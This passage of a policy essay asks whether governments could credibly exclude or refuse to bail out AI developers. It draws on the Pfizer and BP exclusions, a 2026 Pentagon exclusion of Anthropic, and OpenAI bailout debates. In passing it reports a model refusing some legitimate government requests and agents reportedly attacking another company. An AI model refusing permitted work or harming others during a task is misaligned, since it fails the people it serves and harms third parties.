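The officials involved defended the arrangement. Excluding Pfizer would have stopped federal programmes from paying for any of its medicines, including patented ones without a close substitute. Lewis Morris, the inspector general's chief counsel, told CNN that officials had to ask whether excluding the company would harm patients. Michael Loucks, a federal prosecutor, was also concerned about employees who had done nothing wrong. These are the harms that make F so high in the worked example. The exclusion rule was automatic, but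 officials still had discretion because prosecutors could choose which company to charge.

The settlement was still expensive, equal to about two and a half weeks of Pfizer's 2008 revenue of roughly $48 billion. It is less clear whether such payments deter misconduct. Another Pfizer company, Warner-Lambert, had pleaded guilty in 2004 to illegally promoting an epilepsy drug, at a time when Pfizer's salespeople were still promoting Bextra illegally. Much of Warner-Lambert's misconduct predated Pfizer's purchase of the company, but the case had shown Pfizer's management what such promotion could cost.

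Morris told Congress in 2011 that some large companies might believe they were "too big to fire". His office looked for smaller targets. It had required the device maker Synthes to sell Norian, a subsidiary that pleaded guilty in 2010 to crimes connected with unauthorised trials of bone cement. This was a more serious penalty than excluding a shell company, because Norian had real products that Synthes had to give up. In 2011 the office also tried to exclude the chief executive of Forest Laboratories, whom prosecutors had not charged with a crime, but it gave up within months.

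A backstop that excluded only the legal entity that broke the rules would have the same weakness as the Pfizer settlement. An AI developer could assign a risky model to a subsidiary, and if the subsidiary lost its cover, the parent would keep its own and continue the main business. To prevent this, the law would have to exclude every company under common control with the offender, or at least whichever company owned or operated the developer's main models.

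### BP and the suspension that took effect

BP is the strongest example of a state excluding a supplier it depends on. Its Deepwater Horizon disaster killed 11 workers in April 2010 and caused a vast oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. On 15 November 2012 BP agreed to plead guilty to 14 criminal charges, including 11 of manslaughter, and to pay $4 billion in criminal fines and penalties. Thirteen days later the EPA suspended BP and some of its affiliates from new federal contracts, citing a "lack of business integrity".

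The suspension covered new contracts, grants and similar agreements across the federal government. BP also couldn't obtain new leases to drill in federal waters. Existing contracts and leases continued, so BP could keep delivering fuel to the armed forces and producing oil in the Gulf. An agency head could also allow a new purchase if they found a compelling reason.

In February 2013, after a court had accepted the guilty plea, EPA added a second ban, under the Clean Water Act, that barred the Houston headquarters of the convicted subsidiary, BP Exploration and Production, from carrying out federal contracts. BP sued EPA in August, arguing that the suspension was arbitrary, and the British government filed a brief in its support. On 13 March 2014, before any ruling, EPA lifted both bans, and BP agreed to drop its lawsuit and accept five years of requirements on safety, ethics and corporate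 governance. An independent auditor would check BP's compliance every year.

The suspension mattered enough to BP that it went to court over it. BP missed the lease auctions held while it was suspended, and it won more than 20 leases at an auction six days after the ban ended. But the direct cost was small for a company of its size. BP was one of the Pentagon's largest fuel suppliers and sold it over $1 billion of fuel a year, but its total revenue in 2012 was more than $370 billion. By the end of that year it had recorded costs of over $40 billion for the spill. Losing new federal contracts for 15 months added little to this, although BP could not know at the start how long the suspension would last.

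The government also had little to lose. Military fuel has to meet a standard specification, so the Pentagon could buy it from another refinery, perhaps at a somewhat higher price. Other oil companies could bid for the offshore leases, although fewer bidders may have meant lower payments to the Treasury. Existing supplies continued, and BP kept producing oil. In the worked example's terms, F was low because the government excluded BP where substitutes were available and left alone the parts of its business where a sudden halt would have done more damage.

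The timing weakens the example somewhat. EPA suspended BP two and a half years after the explosion, when the well was sealed and BP had agreed to plead guilty. On the day of the suspension, BP pointed out that the government had granted it more than 50 new leases in the Gulf since the accident. A delayed exclusion can still deter a company that cares about future business, and waiting for a guilty plea gave EPA a firm basis for the suspension.

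The legal basis for EPA's suspension of BP also made it easier to lift without embarrassment. Federal rules allow agencies to suspend a supplier to protect the government, but not to punish the supplier. EPA therefore had to judge whether BP was currently fit to do business, and BP could show that it was by accepting outside supervision. A backstop could apply the same test to a developer that had broken safety rules. The state could refuse to cover new models until an independent auditor was satisfied, while still covering harm from models already in use.

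How well this would work against a dominant AI developer depends on whether its customers could switch as easily as a military base changes fuel suppliers. A hospital or government department that has built its software around one developer's model may need months to test and install another. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in 2026 raised the same problem for the armed forces. Refusing cover only for new models would give customers some time to switch, but if the developer's older models soon became obsolete, it could suffer far more from such a ban than BP did.

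## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in 2026

On 27 February 2026 President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the products of Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models. The Defense Department, also called the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024 and kept using it in a war with Iran that began within days of the order. In late November the department still excluded Anthropic from its supply chain. A federal judge in California had struck down one of its two legal grounds for the exclusion, and an appeals court in Washington had upheld the other.

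### A dispute about two limits

Until 2026 the Pentagon treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier. It gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's contract terms for military users already prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the company couldn't see how the armed forces used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

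In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude could not yet handle autonomous warfare reliably and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He added that Anthropic was not second-guessing the military's operations, and he repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

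Officials thought a supplier should have no say in how the armed forces use a lawful tool. In February, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Michael later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the department call them in real time if it needed an exception. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* gives the most general version of the government's argument, which is that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

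If both sides described their intentions accurately, they disagreed more about who would decide how the military used Claude than about the uses themselves. The department did not want to use Claude in the ways Anthropic refused to allow, but it objected to needing Anthropic's agreement.

### The orders of 27 February and the two designations

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic still refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

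Trump posted his order the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline. He gave departments such as Defense six months to phase out Claude and threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during that period. Hegseth then announced that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

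Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, thought Hegseth's threats to exclude Anthropic and to compel it to supply Claude were inconsistent, because using the Defense Production Act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. An official could sincerely believe a supplier was both essential and dangerous, since its conditions are most dangerous when the military can't do without it. But threatening to compel supply made the threat of exclusion less convincing, because it showed Anthropic how much the department wanted to keep Claude.

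On 4 March Anthropic received notice that the department had designated it under two laws. One was section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which Congress passed in 2010 to keep saboteurs out of military information systems. The other was section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The department's reasons under section 3252 came from a four-page memo by Michael dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. On 4 March Michael also emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The next day the department's chief information officer told its units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

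Civilian agencies moved faster. The Treasury, the State Department and the Office of Personnel Management were among those that cut off Claude within days. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. On 26 March Lin blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. She left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

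On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court reviewing the section 4713 designation, refused to suspend it. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with wartime supplies of vital AI, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MeriTalk reported that the decision left Anthropic excluded from Pentagon contracts but able to work with other agencies, and that defence contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche welcomed the decision, arguing that operational control belonged to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

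In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair process. Government lawyers had argued that the department would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract terms without speaking publicly, and that officials would not have kept negotiating after Amodei's statement if his speech had been the problem. Lin answered that Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years without raising concern, and that the punishment came the day after Amodei's statement. She thought the continued talks suggested that officials would have made a quiet deal after publicly punishing the company.

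The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on unrelated business with Anthropic and conceded that no statute authorised it. Lin found that the section 3252 designation was also unlawful, because that law concerns covert sabotage, not open disagreement over a contract. She rejected one of Anthropic's constitutional claims, that the president had exceeded his powers.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one, with Judge Gregory Katsas writing for the majority. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority thought the department's fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation was reasonable, whatever Anthropic intended. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that section 4713 requires malicious intent, just as section 3252 does.

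| | Section 3252 designation | Section 4713 designation |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Must the government suspect malice? | Yes | No |
| Retaliation for speech? | Yes | No causal link |
| Notice required first? | Yes, since nothing was urgent | No, because of wartime urgency |
| Position in November 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

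The judges disagreed largely because they applied different laws, but they also gave different weight to similar evidence. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Lin saw no sign of malice in this. The appeals court counted such refusals in the government's favour, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account of the ruling by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

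On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials who had served in administrations of both parties supported the request, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

### How far the armed forces depended on Claude

Anthropic said in 2024 that it was the first company to deploy frontier models on the government's classified networks. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the military and intelligence agencies reportedly used them for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Other contractors had also built Claude into products they sold to the government, so the department could not remove it just by cancelling its own agreement with Anthropic.

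The department continued to use Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report summarised in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The February orders permitted this, since they allowed six months for the transition, but the continued use suggests that stopping at once would have been disruptive in wartime. The department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, and a replacement would presumably need similar checks.

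The Pentagon had other suppliers. Hegseth told Amodei in February that he had many, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. By 1 May, xAI, Google and six other technology companies had agreed to provide AI for classified systems. In the worked example's terms, these alternatives and the six-month transition lowered F, the cost of going without the firm, much as having other fuel suppliers did when the government suspended BP. The agreements alone do not show how well or how soon the new models replaced Claude.

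The change also burdened contractors. One Anthropic partner moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. Trade associations told Lin that the orders had frozen partnerships and disrupted workflows, and that some of their members had to re-engineer products to keep their Pentagon contracts. The associations were supporting Anthropic in court and gave no total for these costs.

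Anthropic then developed a model that the government could not easily get elsewhere. Mythos, announced on 7 April, was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities that the company limited access to about 50 partners. Ten days later Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it. News reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos and that the White House budget office was preparing for other agencies to use it. In May Michael told CNBC that Mythos was "a separate national security moment".

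Lin had blocked the president's order on 26 March, so NASA's later use of Mythos does not show that officials had changed their minds about exclusion. The National Security Agency's reported use of the model is stronger evidence, because the agency belongs to the Defense Department, whose section 4713 designation was still in force. If the reports were correct, one part of the department was adopting Anthropic's newest model while another was removing the older ones. The government's continuing work with Anthropic did not sway the appeals court, which considered that work limited.

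The department thus carried out the exclusion where it had substitutes for Claude, but officials sought cooperation on the model they could not replace. A backstop could follow the same pattern. A dominant developer might expect the state to enforce exclusion only until the developer had a capability the state badly wanted, and that expectation would give it a reason to build one.

The department's official position had not softened by November. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk. Asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude, he said it was not using the model for "war activities" or for the things Anthropic refused to do, which did not rule out other uses. He also complained that Anthropic's terms prohibited weapons development and battlefield management. These restrictions are broader than the two Lin found still in dispute in February.

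The government also showed that it could interrupt Anthropic's wider business. On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of users and a related model, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Three days later, Harris and Cho report, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer, and restored access after the department lifted the restriction on 30 June.

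The June order affected ordinary customers as well as government users, so in that respect it was closer than the Pentagon ban to suspending a developer's licence. But the model had been released only three days earlier, so hardly anyone could have come to depend on it. The episode is therefore weak evidence of whether a government would accept the same interruption to a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year.

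### What exclusion cost Anthropic

The lost contract was small relative to Anthropic's revenue. It was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year on average. That was about 0.7 percent of Anthropic's run-rate revenue, an annual estimate based on current sales, which was $14 billion in February 2026. By May, run-rate revenue had passed $47 billion, and the contract's share had fallen to about 0.2 percent.

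It isn't clear that Anthropic lost even this contract outright. The appeals judges wrote in April that the department had terminated its contracts with Anthropic, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. But government lawyers in California argued that the government had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts.

Hegseth's ban on contractors was the more serious threat. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's actions. In its own forecast, made for a lawsuit, the company estimated that if all the measures took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected with the department. Its 2026 revenue would fall by several billion dollars. The growth in revenue doesn't disprove this forecast, because Lin's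 injunction blocked the most damaging measures after four weeks. The dispute also brought Anthropic publicity, and Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store on 28 February.

A deterrent needs both a believable threat and a heavy enough loss. Hegseth carried out his threat, so Anthropic would have been wrong to treat it as a bluff. But the company still refused, because it valued its two limits more than the contract or because it expected the courts to block the wider measures. Even when a state is certain to exclude a developer, the threat won't change the developer's behaviour if the developer can bear the loss.

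Losing backstop cover could hurt a developer far more if the law barred it from operating uninsured, but the state would then have more reason to hesitate before excluding it. The Pentagon could act quickly partly because it was withdrawing its own business while most of Anthropic's other customers kept using Claude.

The treatment of Anthropic may also have influenced other developers. Lin thought officials wanted to make a public example of it for other AI companies and defence contractors. By May, eight companies had agreed to supply classified systems. However, Hegseth had told Amodei that the department's other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's objections, so they may not have needed a warning.

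### Notice, reasons and retaliation

Anthropic lost its Pentagon business for keeping limits that it considered necessary for safety and the Pentagon considered an intrusion, rather than for breaking safety rules. The government was deciding what to buy, not whose losses to cover, so no victim's compensation was at stake. The country was at war, but no AI disaster was under way. The case therefore can't show how officials would treat a developer whose system had just caused mass harm.

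The reversal of roles exposes a conflict of interest, because a department that relies on a developer may want fewer safeguards than a safety regulator does. The former officials argue that no company can keep its safety commitments "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". If the military had a say in which developers kept backstop cover, it could protect a useful developer that broke the rules, or threaten a careful one to get better terms.

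The constitutional parts of the rulings would matter to a backstop even though both cases concerned government purchasing. Lin held that a government that damages a company's reputation and also removes its right to compete for contracts must normally warn the company, disclose its unclassified evidence and allow at least a written reply before acting. She relied on an August decision by the D.C. Circuit about Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. A developer that lost its backstop cover could make a similar claim, and probably a stronger one if the law promised cover to everyone who met the conditions.

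In Anthropic's case, the D.C. Circuit excused the lack of notice because of the Iran war. It added that Anthropic had later been able to respond and had not changed Hegseth's mind. An agency that excluded a developer before any disaster could seldom claim the same urgency, so it should expect to give notice. If a model posed an immediate danger, a short suspension followed by a hearing would be easier to defend than permanent exclusion without one. Notice would give customers time to find another supplier, but it would also give a dominant developer time to lobby.

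Prior notice might have corrected a factual mistake. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems. The government dropped Michael's claim and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic could influence Claude through training and updates. Lin was unconvinced, because the department tests each new version and decides when to deploy it.

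The order in which officials acted also damaged their case in California. Hegseth announced his decision on Friday, and Michael supplied the reasons on Monday while he was still negotiating with the company. Department regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, not to Michael. Section 3252 required Hegseth to explain to Congress why no milder measure would work, but his letters did not. According to its appeal brief (Anthropic 2026), the company did not receive the formal determination of 3 March until 19 March, after it had sued.

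The department could have used slower and better-tested methods. Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, points out that the department invoked a rarely used law instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement. Lin noted that the ordinary rules on suspension and debarment can also restrict a company's work as a subcontractor. The Environmental Protection Agency used these rules against BP. A backstop agency could avoid most of Lin's objections by keeping its investigators separate from anyone who negotiates with developers and writing down its reasons before announcing a decision.

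Small differences in statutory wording could decide whether a court upholds an exclusion. Section 3252 refers to the risk that an adversary may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system, while section 4713 uses "otherwise manipulate". The D.C. Circuit read "otherwise manipulate" as requiring no malice. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer objects that this reading could cover almost any supplier, including a cloud company that warns it will cut off a customer over unpaid bills.

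Such broad language in a backstop would weaken the incentive to follow the rules, because a developer that could lose its cover without doing anything wrong would gain less by behaving well. Legislators might still want it because it makes exclusion easier to defend in court. A list of specific violations would deter more, though the agency would have to prove that one had occurred.

Claims of retaliation would be hard to avoid, since developers often argue publicly about safety rules. The government has to show that it would have done the same if the company had kept quiet. In April, the appeals judges traced the designation to Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In September, they found no causal link between the designation and the company's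 speech. Lin reached the opposite conclusion, partly because Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" when he announced its punishment. If an independent auditor found a listed violation, a backstop agency would have a reason to exclude the developer that was unrelated to the developer's speech. The agency could also point to its equal treatment of other developers, but there are only about five, so it would have few comparisons.

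Procedural mistakes alone might not be enough for a court to overturn a developer's exclusion. In the Hesai case the D.C. Circuit left the company's designation in place while the Pentagon corrected its procedure. Lin cancelled Anthropic's because she found that the government also had no valid ground for it. How long exclusion lasts while the courts decide may matter as much to a developer as the final ruling. Lin suspended the president's order after 27 days, but the section 4713 designation remained in force throughout the litigation. A developer that expected a court to restore its cover within a month would have little reason to fear losing it.

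## OpenAI and the promise of no federal bailout for AI

The Pentagon could drop Anthropic partly because other developers were ready to supply it. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, used the same reasoning in November 2025 when he promised that the government would not bail out AI companies. He argued that if one failed, others would take its place. Since then, Sacks has left his post, and the administration has discussed taking shares in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

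### The "backstop" remark and the promise

OpenAI had been asking for federal help for months. In March 2025 it recommended tax credits and loans for companies building AI infrastructure. On 27 October it asked the White House science office to extend a 35 percent tax credit, meant for chip factories, to AI data centres. It also suggested grants, loans and loan guarantees to help American manufacturers expand, including makers of electricity grid equipment. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) later quoted these requests in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

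On 5 November, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in a Wall Street Journal interview that the government could provide a "backstop", a guarantee that would let companies finance data-centre chips. Asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she replied, "Exactly." Later that day she wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word had "muddied the point", according to *Sam Altman says he doesn’t want the government to bail out OpenAI*.

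Friar was talking about loans, not about coverage for AI disasters. Under the guarantee she described, the state would repay lenders if a company couldn't.

Sacks responded on X the next day, "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He added that the United States had at least five major frontier developers and that the government wanted to make permits and power generation easier, the radio station WMBD reported. Altman then posted that OpenAI did not "have or want" government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad business decisions, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). According to the technology site CIOL, he thought governments could build and own computing capacity for strategic purposes, while the market decided which private companies succeeded.

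Altman's statement was narrower than it sounded. Warren pointed out that he had declined guarantees for OpenAI but not for the AI industry as a whole, and that OpenAI would benefit greatly from industry-wide support. Altman was also describing what the company wanted while it could still raise money privately. A company about to fail would have strong reason to seek help, and a government worried about the consequences might offer it without being asked.

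Sacks's promise covered the whole industry, but the reason he gave for it applies only to the failure of a single firm. If all five developers ran out of money together, none could take another's place. He had also acknowledged in August 2025 that competition might not last. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reports that he called the rivalry between five American companies a "Goldilocks" situation, but added that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

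### Warren's questions and the new Congress

On 18 November 2025 Warren wrote to Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). She asked whether officials had prepared any plan for an "explicit or implicit backstop" for an AI company, and when they would use it. She suspected that OpenAI might be tying itself to the government and the economy to force the state to step in. Her evidence was the company's deals, debts and requests for help, which would look much the same if OpenAI only wanted to grow quickly.

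Warren asked for answers by 1 December. She later wrote to Altman that Sacks had still not replied by 28 January. She asked Altman what OpenAI had discussed with the government about loan guarantees, how much they would reduce its interest costs, and whether it would share the resulting gains with the public. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

In her letter to Altman, Warren also estimated how far OpenAI's planned spending exceeded its income. The company had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or roughly $175 billion a year, when its annualised revenue was $20 billion. Warren took OpenAI's sales forecasts of $100 billion in 2028 and $200 billion in 2030, and assumed $200 billion for every year from 2029 to 2033. Those sales would total $1.1 trillion, $300 billion less than the company had committed to spend.

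This gap doesn't mean OpenAI will become insolvent. Warren left out revenue from 2026 and 2027, which the company had expected to total $90 billion. But she treated all later revenue as available for these commitments, although OpenAI also has to pay staff and other costs. The company could also raise more money or build less, and Friar had mentioned "pulling back on investment" as an option.

Warren may soon be able to press harder. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 56 Senate seats. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Democratic lawmakers have promised to investigate AI companies, but Lau and colleagues report that it is still unclear how Congress will approach AI.

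Some campaigners want Democrats to rule out a bailout in advance. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, asked the party on 20 November to reject public funds for the AI industry under any circumstance (*RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout*, 2026). Anthropic had gone public the day before, and its shares had already lost more than 20 percent of their value, according to Common Dreams' *‘Not One Dollar’*.

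In the earlier worked example, a public pledge by individual lawmakers would raise R, the value the state places on keeping its word, because they would face voters if they broke it. But a pledge that holds "under any circumstance" is the least believable kind, because lenders will assume that lawmakers would reconsider if the damage became severe enough.

A government can also help companies without calling it a rescue. *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) applies law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash or credit guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser regulation or tax relief. Its main example is a bill to speed up permits for energy projects and data centres, which the Senate passed in November and the House had not yet approved. Dylan Gyauch-Lewis also works with the Revolving Door Project,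 so the article and the group's appeal are not independent.

Calling the permit bill a bailout stretches the word, because faster permits would help healthy companies as well as failing ones. Another of their examples matters more for exclusion. On 12 November the White House urged federal agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer believe this would protect AI developers from claims over incidents such as the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. If they are right, developers would get some of the benefit of a public backstop without meeting any safety conditions, and the state would have less to withdraw from one that behaved badly.

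### Whether rivals could replace a failed developer

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, has figures that support Sacks's argument. It found that the developer with the most capable model changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. It estimates that open models, which anyone can download and run, are about four months behind the best models.

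If the leading developer disappeared, customers who moved to its nearest rival might lose only a couple of months of progress. Open models would limit the loss even if several developers failed, as long as someone had the computers to run them. But a general measure of capability can hide a lead in one field, such as the one Anthropic's Mythos had in finding software vulnerabilities.

A company can also be hard to replace even if its model isn't the best, because the harm from losing it depends on how many people use it and for what. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80 percent of AI deployments. If those three had equal shares and one shut down, the remaining providers would have to handle about 36 percent more work to serve its users.

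That extra work may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Much of the computing power OpenAI uses belongs to companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, and the data centres would still exist if OpenAI went bankrupt. Their owners would want new tenants, and OpenAI's rivals would have new customers to serve. But the transfer would take time, and some of the cloud companies might be in financial trouble themselves.

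Customers would also have to adapt their software, test the new model and retrain staff. The Pentagon allowed six months to remove Anthropic's Claude, and some contractors had to redesign products. That is a rough guide to how long switching takes, and it is more than three times the median lead that Epoch measured. A rival will probably have a comparable model well before a hospital or bank can move to it, so F depends more on customers' ability to switch than on the model's quality.

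Suppose that losing a developer harms the public by 20 units a week until its customers have moved, in the worked example's invented units. If the move takes 26 weeks and the service stops at once, F is 520. In that example, the state refused a rescue only when F was 150 or less, so it would rescue this developer. If the service continued for the first 20 weeks, only six weeks of harm would remain, so F would fall to 120 and the state could let the company fail.

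Bankruptcy can provide that time. In the United States, a bankrupt company can keep operating under a court's supervision while its owners lose their investment. If customers pay a developer more than it costs to run its existing models, it could stop training new ones and keep serving those customers. If they pay less, someone would have to cover the difference, and private lenders might refuse. A small public loan to keep the service running would still be a kind of rescue, but the developer's owners would gain little from it.

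A safety exclusion might leave customers no time to switch. If the state withdrew cover because a model was dangerous, it would be unlikely to want customers to use that model for another 20 weeks. Because customers can replace OpenAI only if they have time, it is more believable that the government would refuse to pay OpenAI's debts than that it would suddenly shut down the company's main model.

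### Firms tied together by investment and debt

Rivals can take over only if they survive the first company's collapse. Developers, chipmakers and cloud companies have invested in one another and promised to buy one another's products, which economists call circular financing. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reviewed 14 such deals made since 2023. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) reports that the deals involved about $300 billion in equity investments and $650 billion in debt. In exchange, the companies receiving the money committed to about $1.4 trillion in future purchases. OpenAI's own commitments also total about $1.4 trillion, but the IMF's figure covers deals with several companies.

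In late 2025 Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI, and OpenAI had promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. At OpenAI's 2026 valuation of more than $850 billion, a stake of that size would be worth about $230 billion. If OpenAI failed, Microsoft could lose most of the stake's value and most of the orders at the same time. According to Financial Express' *$650 bn in debt, $1.4 tn in future revenue*, the IMF calls this "wrong-way risk" because the investments lose value just when the expected revenue disappears.

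Such losses could be enormous without endangering Microsoft. The IMF found that the investors in these deals were generally financially sound, but that the companies they had invested in were weaker and accounted for about $320 billion of the debt. Some of OpenAI's suppliers have also borrowed heavily. Warren cites a Financial Times estimate that OpenAI's partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centres for it, and describes one of them, CoreWeave, as "saddled with massive debt". A government that refused to rescue OpenAI might still have to decide whether to rescue the company that owns the computers OpenAI uses.

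The IMF has become more concerned over the past year. In October 2025 its chief economist thought a fall in AI shares would not necessarily spread through the financial system, because investors had mostly financed the boom with equity, according to Realtid's *IMF*, a Swedish news report. In April 2026 the IMF still judged that the effect on financial stability appeared modest. By October 2026 it ranked an AI-driven market correction as one of three main risks. Large cloud companies' share of new investment-grade corporate bonds had meanwhile risen from under 1 percent in 2024 to 10 percent. Realtid also reports that a hedge fund, Situational Awareness, had to sell assets in July after losing money on concentrated AI investments made with borrowed money.

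Even so, the economic damage the IMF estimates is much smaller than that of the 2008 financial crisis. Financial Express reports that in one IMF scenario, a reversal of AI investment lowers global output by up to 0.4 percent by 2028. World output is above $100 trillion a year, so a 0.4 percent loss would be more than $400 billion. The scenario is not a forecast, and it appears to measure the effects of lower investment, not the disruption to businesses that suddenly lose an AI service.

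Vamvakidis and Wu also warn that high public debt and borrowing costs leave governments much less room to support the economy than in the past. This raises B, the cost of a rescue, and makes a refusal more believable. But a government that refused one company would also have less money to deal with the consequences if it had misjudged them. The IMF's remedy is to act earlier, by limiting borrowing in the AI industry and requiring banks to hold more capital against loans to it. Such limits would lower F, because fewer lenders would be in danger when a developer failed.

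The case for believing Sacks is therefore fairly strong if OpenAI gets into trouble while its rivals and suppliers are healthy, but weak if investors lose confidence in the whole industry. The government may not know at first which is happening, because an industry-wide collapse could begin with one company missing a payment. Officials who remember Lehman might then support OpenAI rather than risk a wider collapse.

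### Bad debts and disasters

The dispute between Warren and OpenAI is about debts, which a developer can fail to pay without breaking any safety rule. The main losers would be its shareholders and lenders, who took the risk in the hope of profit. A government could keep Sacks's promise to let them bear their losses and still compensate the victims of an AI disaster. But a law meant to deter unsafe conduct would have to end the liability cover and also rule out later loans, or a dominant developer could still hope for a rescue.

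The loan guarantees Friar described could cause a different problem. Suppose the government has guaranteed $50 billion of a developer's debt, and the developer then causes a disaster that costs far more than the $20 billion it owns. The state can refuse to pay the developer's other liabilities, but it still owes the lenders $50 billion because it made the guarantee to them. Since the lenders lose nothing, they would have had no reason to ask whether the developer was safe before lending to it.

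The state could write guarantees that lapse when a developer loses its safety cover. Lenders would then have a reason to check the developer's conduct, and might do so more carefully than a government department. They would also charge more for the extra risk, which would reduce the savings on borrowing that make a guarantee attractive to the developer.

A disaster could also cause the whole sector to fail. Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of output if it triggered a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. This is a worst case rather than a prediction. They compare it to the aftermath of the 11 September 2001 attacks, when the collapse of terrorism insurance froze construction and grounded aviation. If insurers stopped covering every AI developer after one company's disaster, its rivals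 would struggle to take on its customers, and Sacks's reason for refusing a rescue would no longer apply.

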